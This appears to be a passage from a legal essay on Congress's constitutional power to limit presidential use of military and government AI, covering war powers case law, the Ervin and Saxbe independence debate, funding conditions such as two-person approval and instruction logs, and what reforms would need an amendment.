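The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, but Congress has the power to declare war, raise armies and make rules for them. In his opinion in the steel seizure case, Justice Jackson would have given the president wide latitude to command forces against the outside world, and much less to turn them inward. The same distinction is sensible for military AI.

Congress has strong authority to impose safeguards on domestic uses of government AI. Since 1878 the Posse Comitatus Act has made it a crime to use the army to enforce the law without authorization from the Constitution or Congress. Congress could similarly ban armed AI systems from policing protests, or allow them only with a judge's approval. A president might claim an inherent power to protect federal buildings and staff, but that power would cover far fewer situations than general policing.

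The president's best argument against limits abroad comes from Chief Justice Salmon Chase's opinion in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866). Chase wrote that Congress can't interfere with the command of forces or the conduct of campaigns. A law that made a general get a judge's consent before each strike would do that. Even Sotomayor's dissent accepts that courts could protect the president if Congress kept him from doing his job in war or foreign affairs.

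Congress has also succeeded in limiting presidents. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship under presidential orders that went beyond a statute. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Court stopped President Bush's military trials at Guantánamo Bay because they didn't follow rules that Congress had made. Congress also cut off money for combat in Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia from August 1973, and Nixon signed the law.

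These cases favor rules that Congress writes before fighting starts. The scholars writing in Lawfare ask whether military AI should have built-in legal limits that commanders can't easily override. Congress can probably require such limits, because it decides which weapons to buy and on what conditions. For example, it could refuse to fund autonomous weapons that can fire without two people's approval. Congress would have a much weaker legal claim to name the officer who must approve a particular upcoming strike.

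Congress has a fair argument that it can require a second official to approve a nuclear first strike, since a first strike starts a war and only Congress can declare one. Requiring the same approval for retaliation, with missiles already on their way, would come much closer to interfering with the president's own power to repel an attack.

### Ervin and Saxbe

In December 1973, two months after Cox's dismissal, Senator Sam Ervin introduced a bill to make the Justice Department independent. The attorney general would have served six years, and the president could have removed him only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Ervin argued that "not one syllable" of the Constitution prohibited this, because Congress had created the attorney general's office and could take back whatever powers it had given.

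The Constitution also lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out the powers of any federal officer, which would include the president. But Eddington recounts that at hearings in 1974, Attorney General William Saxbe said real independence for the Justice Department "could not be done without a constitutional amendment".

Ervin had good support at the time from *Humphrey's Executor*, but under current law Saxbe was right. In *Slaughter*, Roberts rejected Congress's theory partly because it would let Congress take over most of the Justice Department, so he treated what Ervin wanted as obviously wrong. An independent prosecutor for officials who misuse government AI would face the same objection unless the role were as limited as the independent counsel's in *Morrison*.

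### What Congress could still do

The president's lawyers want limits on Congress that go beyond *Slaughter*. The 2026 Justice Department opinion on presidential records holds that Congress can't impose permanent disclosure duties on the presidency or its immediate staff. Administrations of both parties have made this kind of argument. In 1996, under President Clinton, the department's lawyers concluded that Congress couldn't put an inspector general in the president's own office.

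The 2026 opinion gives officials an excuse to disobey the law until someone with standing sues. Eddington argues that the opinion is worse than a court defeat, because a president can stop enforcing a law that his own lawyers consider invalid. That danger is real, but he overstates it. Three weeks before his essay appeared, Judge Bates had ordered White House staff to keep preserving records.

Even if courts accepted all of these arguments, Congress could still regulate agencies that it created. It could:

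- require agencies to log instructions to their AI systems, including any that arrive from the White House
- ban specific uses, such as matching tax records against travel records, and let the people harmed sue
- refuse to pay for AI systems that lack a second approval or a log
- make high-stakes actions wait until the agency has notified Congress or a judge has ruled
- subpoena particular presidential records for a stated legislative purpose, which the 2026 opinion accepts
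- create expert bodies of its own to study the logs

Congress has firm support for setting up independent agencies to help it with its own work, which the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Slaughter* it may do. Bhagwat and Brownstein propose expert agencies, with members from both parties, that would draft bills and be entitled to a prompt vote in each house. They had subjects like cryptocurrency in mind, but such an agency could also draft limits on government AI, though it couldn't apply them to anyone.

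Criminal penalties would deter aides more than the president, because in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers. But the president can pardon people who break federal law for him, which weakens the deterrent for aides too.

The president's veto is a more immediate obstacle than the courts. Gorsuch noted that Congress can delegate power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back. Even the Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 will be short of two-thirds in both houses. Congress has more leverage over spending, because the president needs a new spending law every year and gets nothing if Congress refuses to pass one. But a government shutdown also hurts the people whose benefits Congress wants to protect.

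### What would need an amendment

Under current case law, Congress would need a constitutional amendment to create a senior executive official who could refuse the president's order and keep the job. It would also need one for an independent Justice Department, a committee veto, or a rule requiring commanders abroad to get outside consent for individual operations. An inspector general for the White House might need one too, but no court has decided the question.

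A constitutional amendment requires approval by two-thirds of both houses of Congress and 38 states, and the states last ratified one in 1992. Eddington thinks an amendment is the only reform that would hold, because a president's lawyers couldn't declare it void. But both they and judges could still interpret it narrowly. The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, yet Southern states kept most Black citizens from voting until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and the federal government enforced it.
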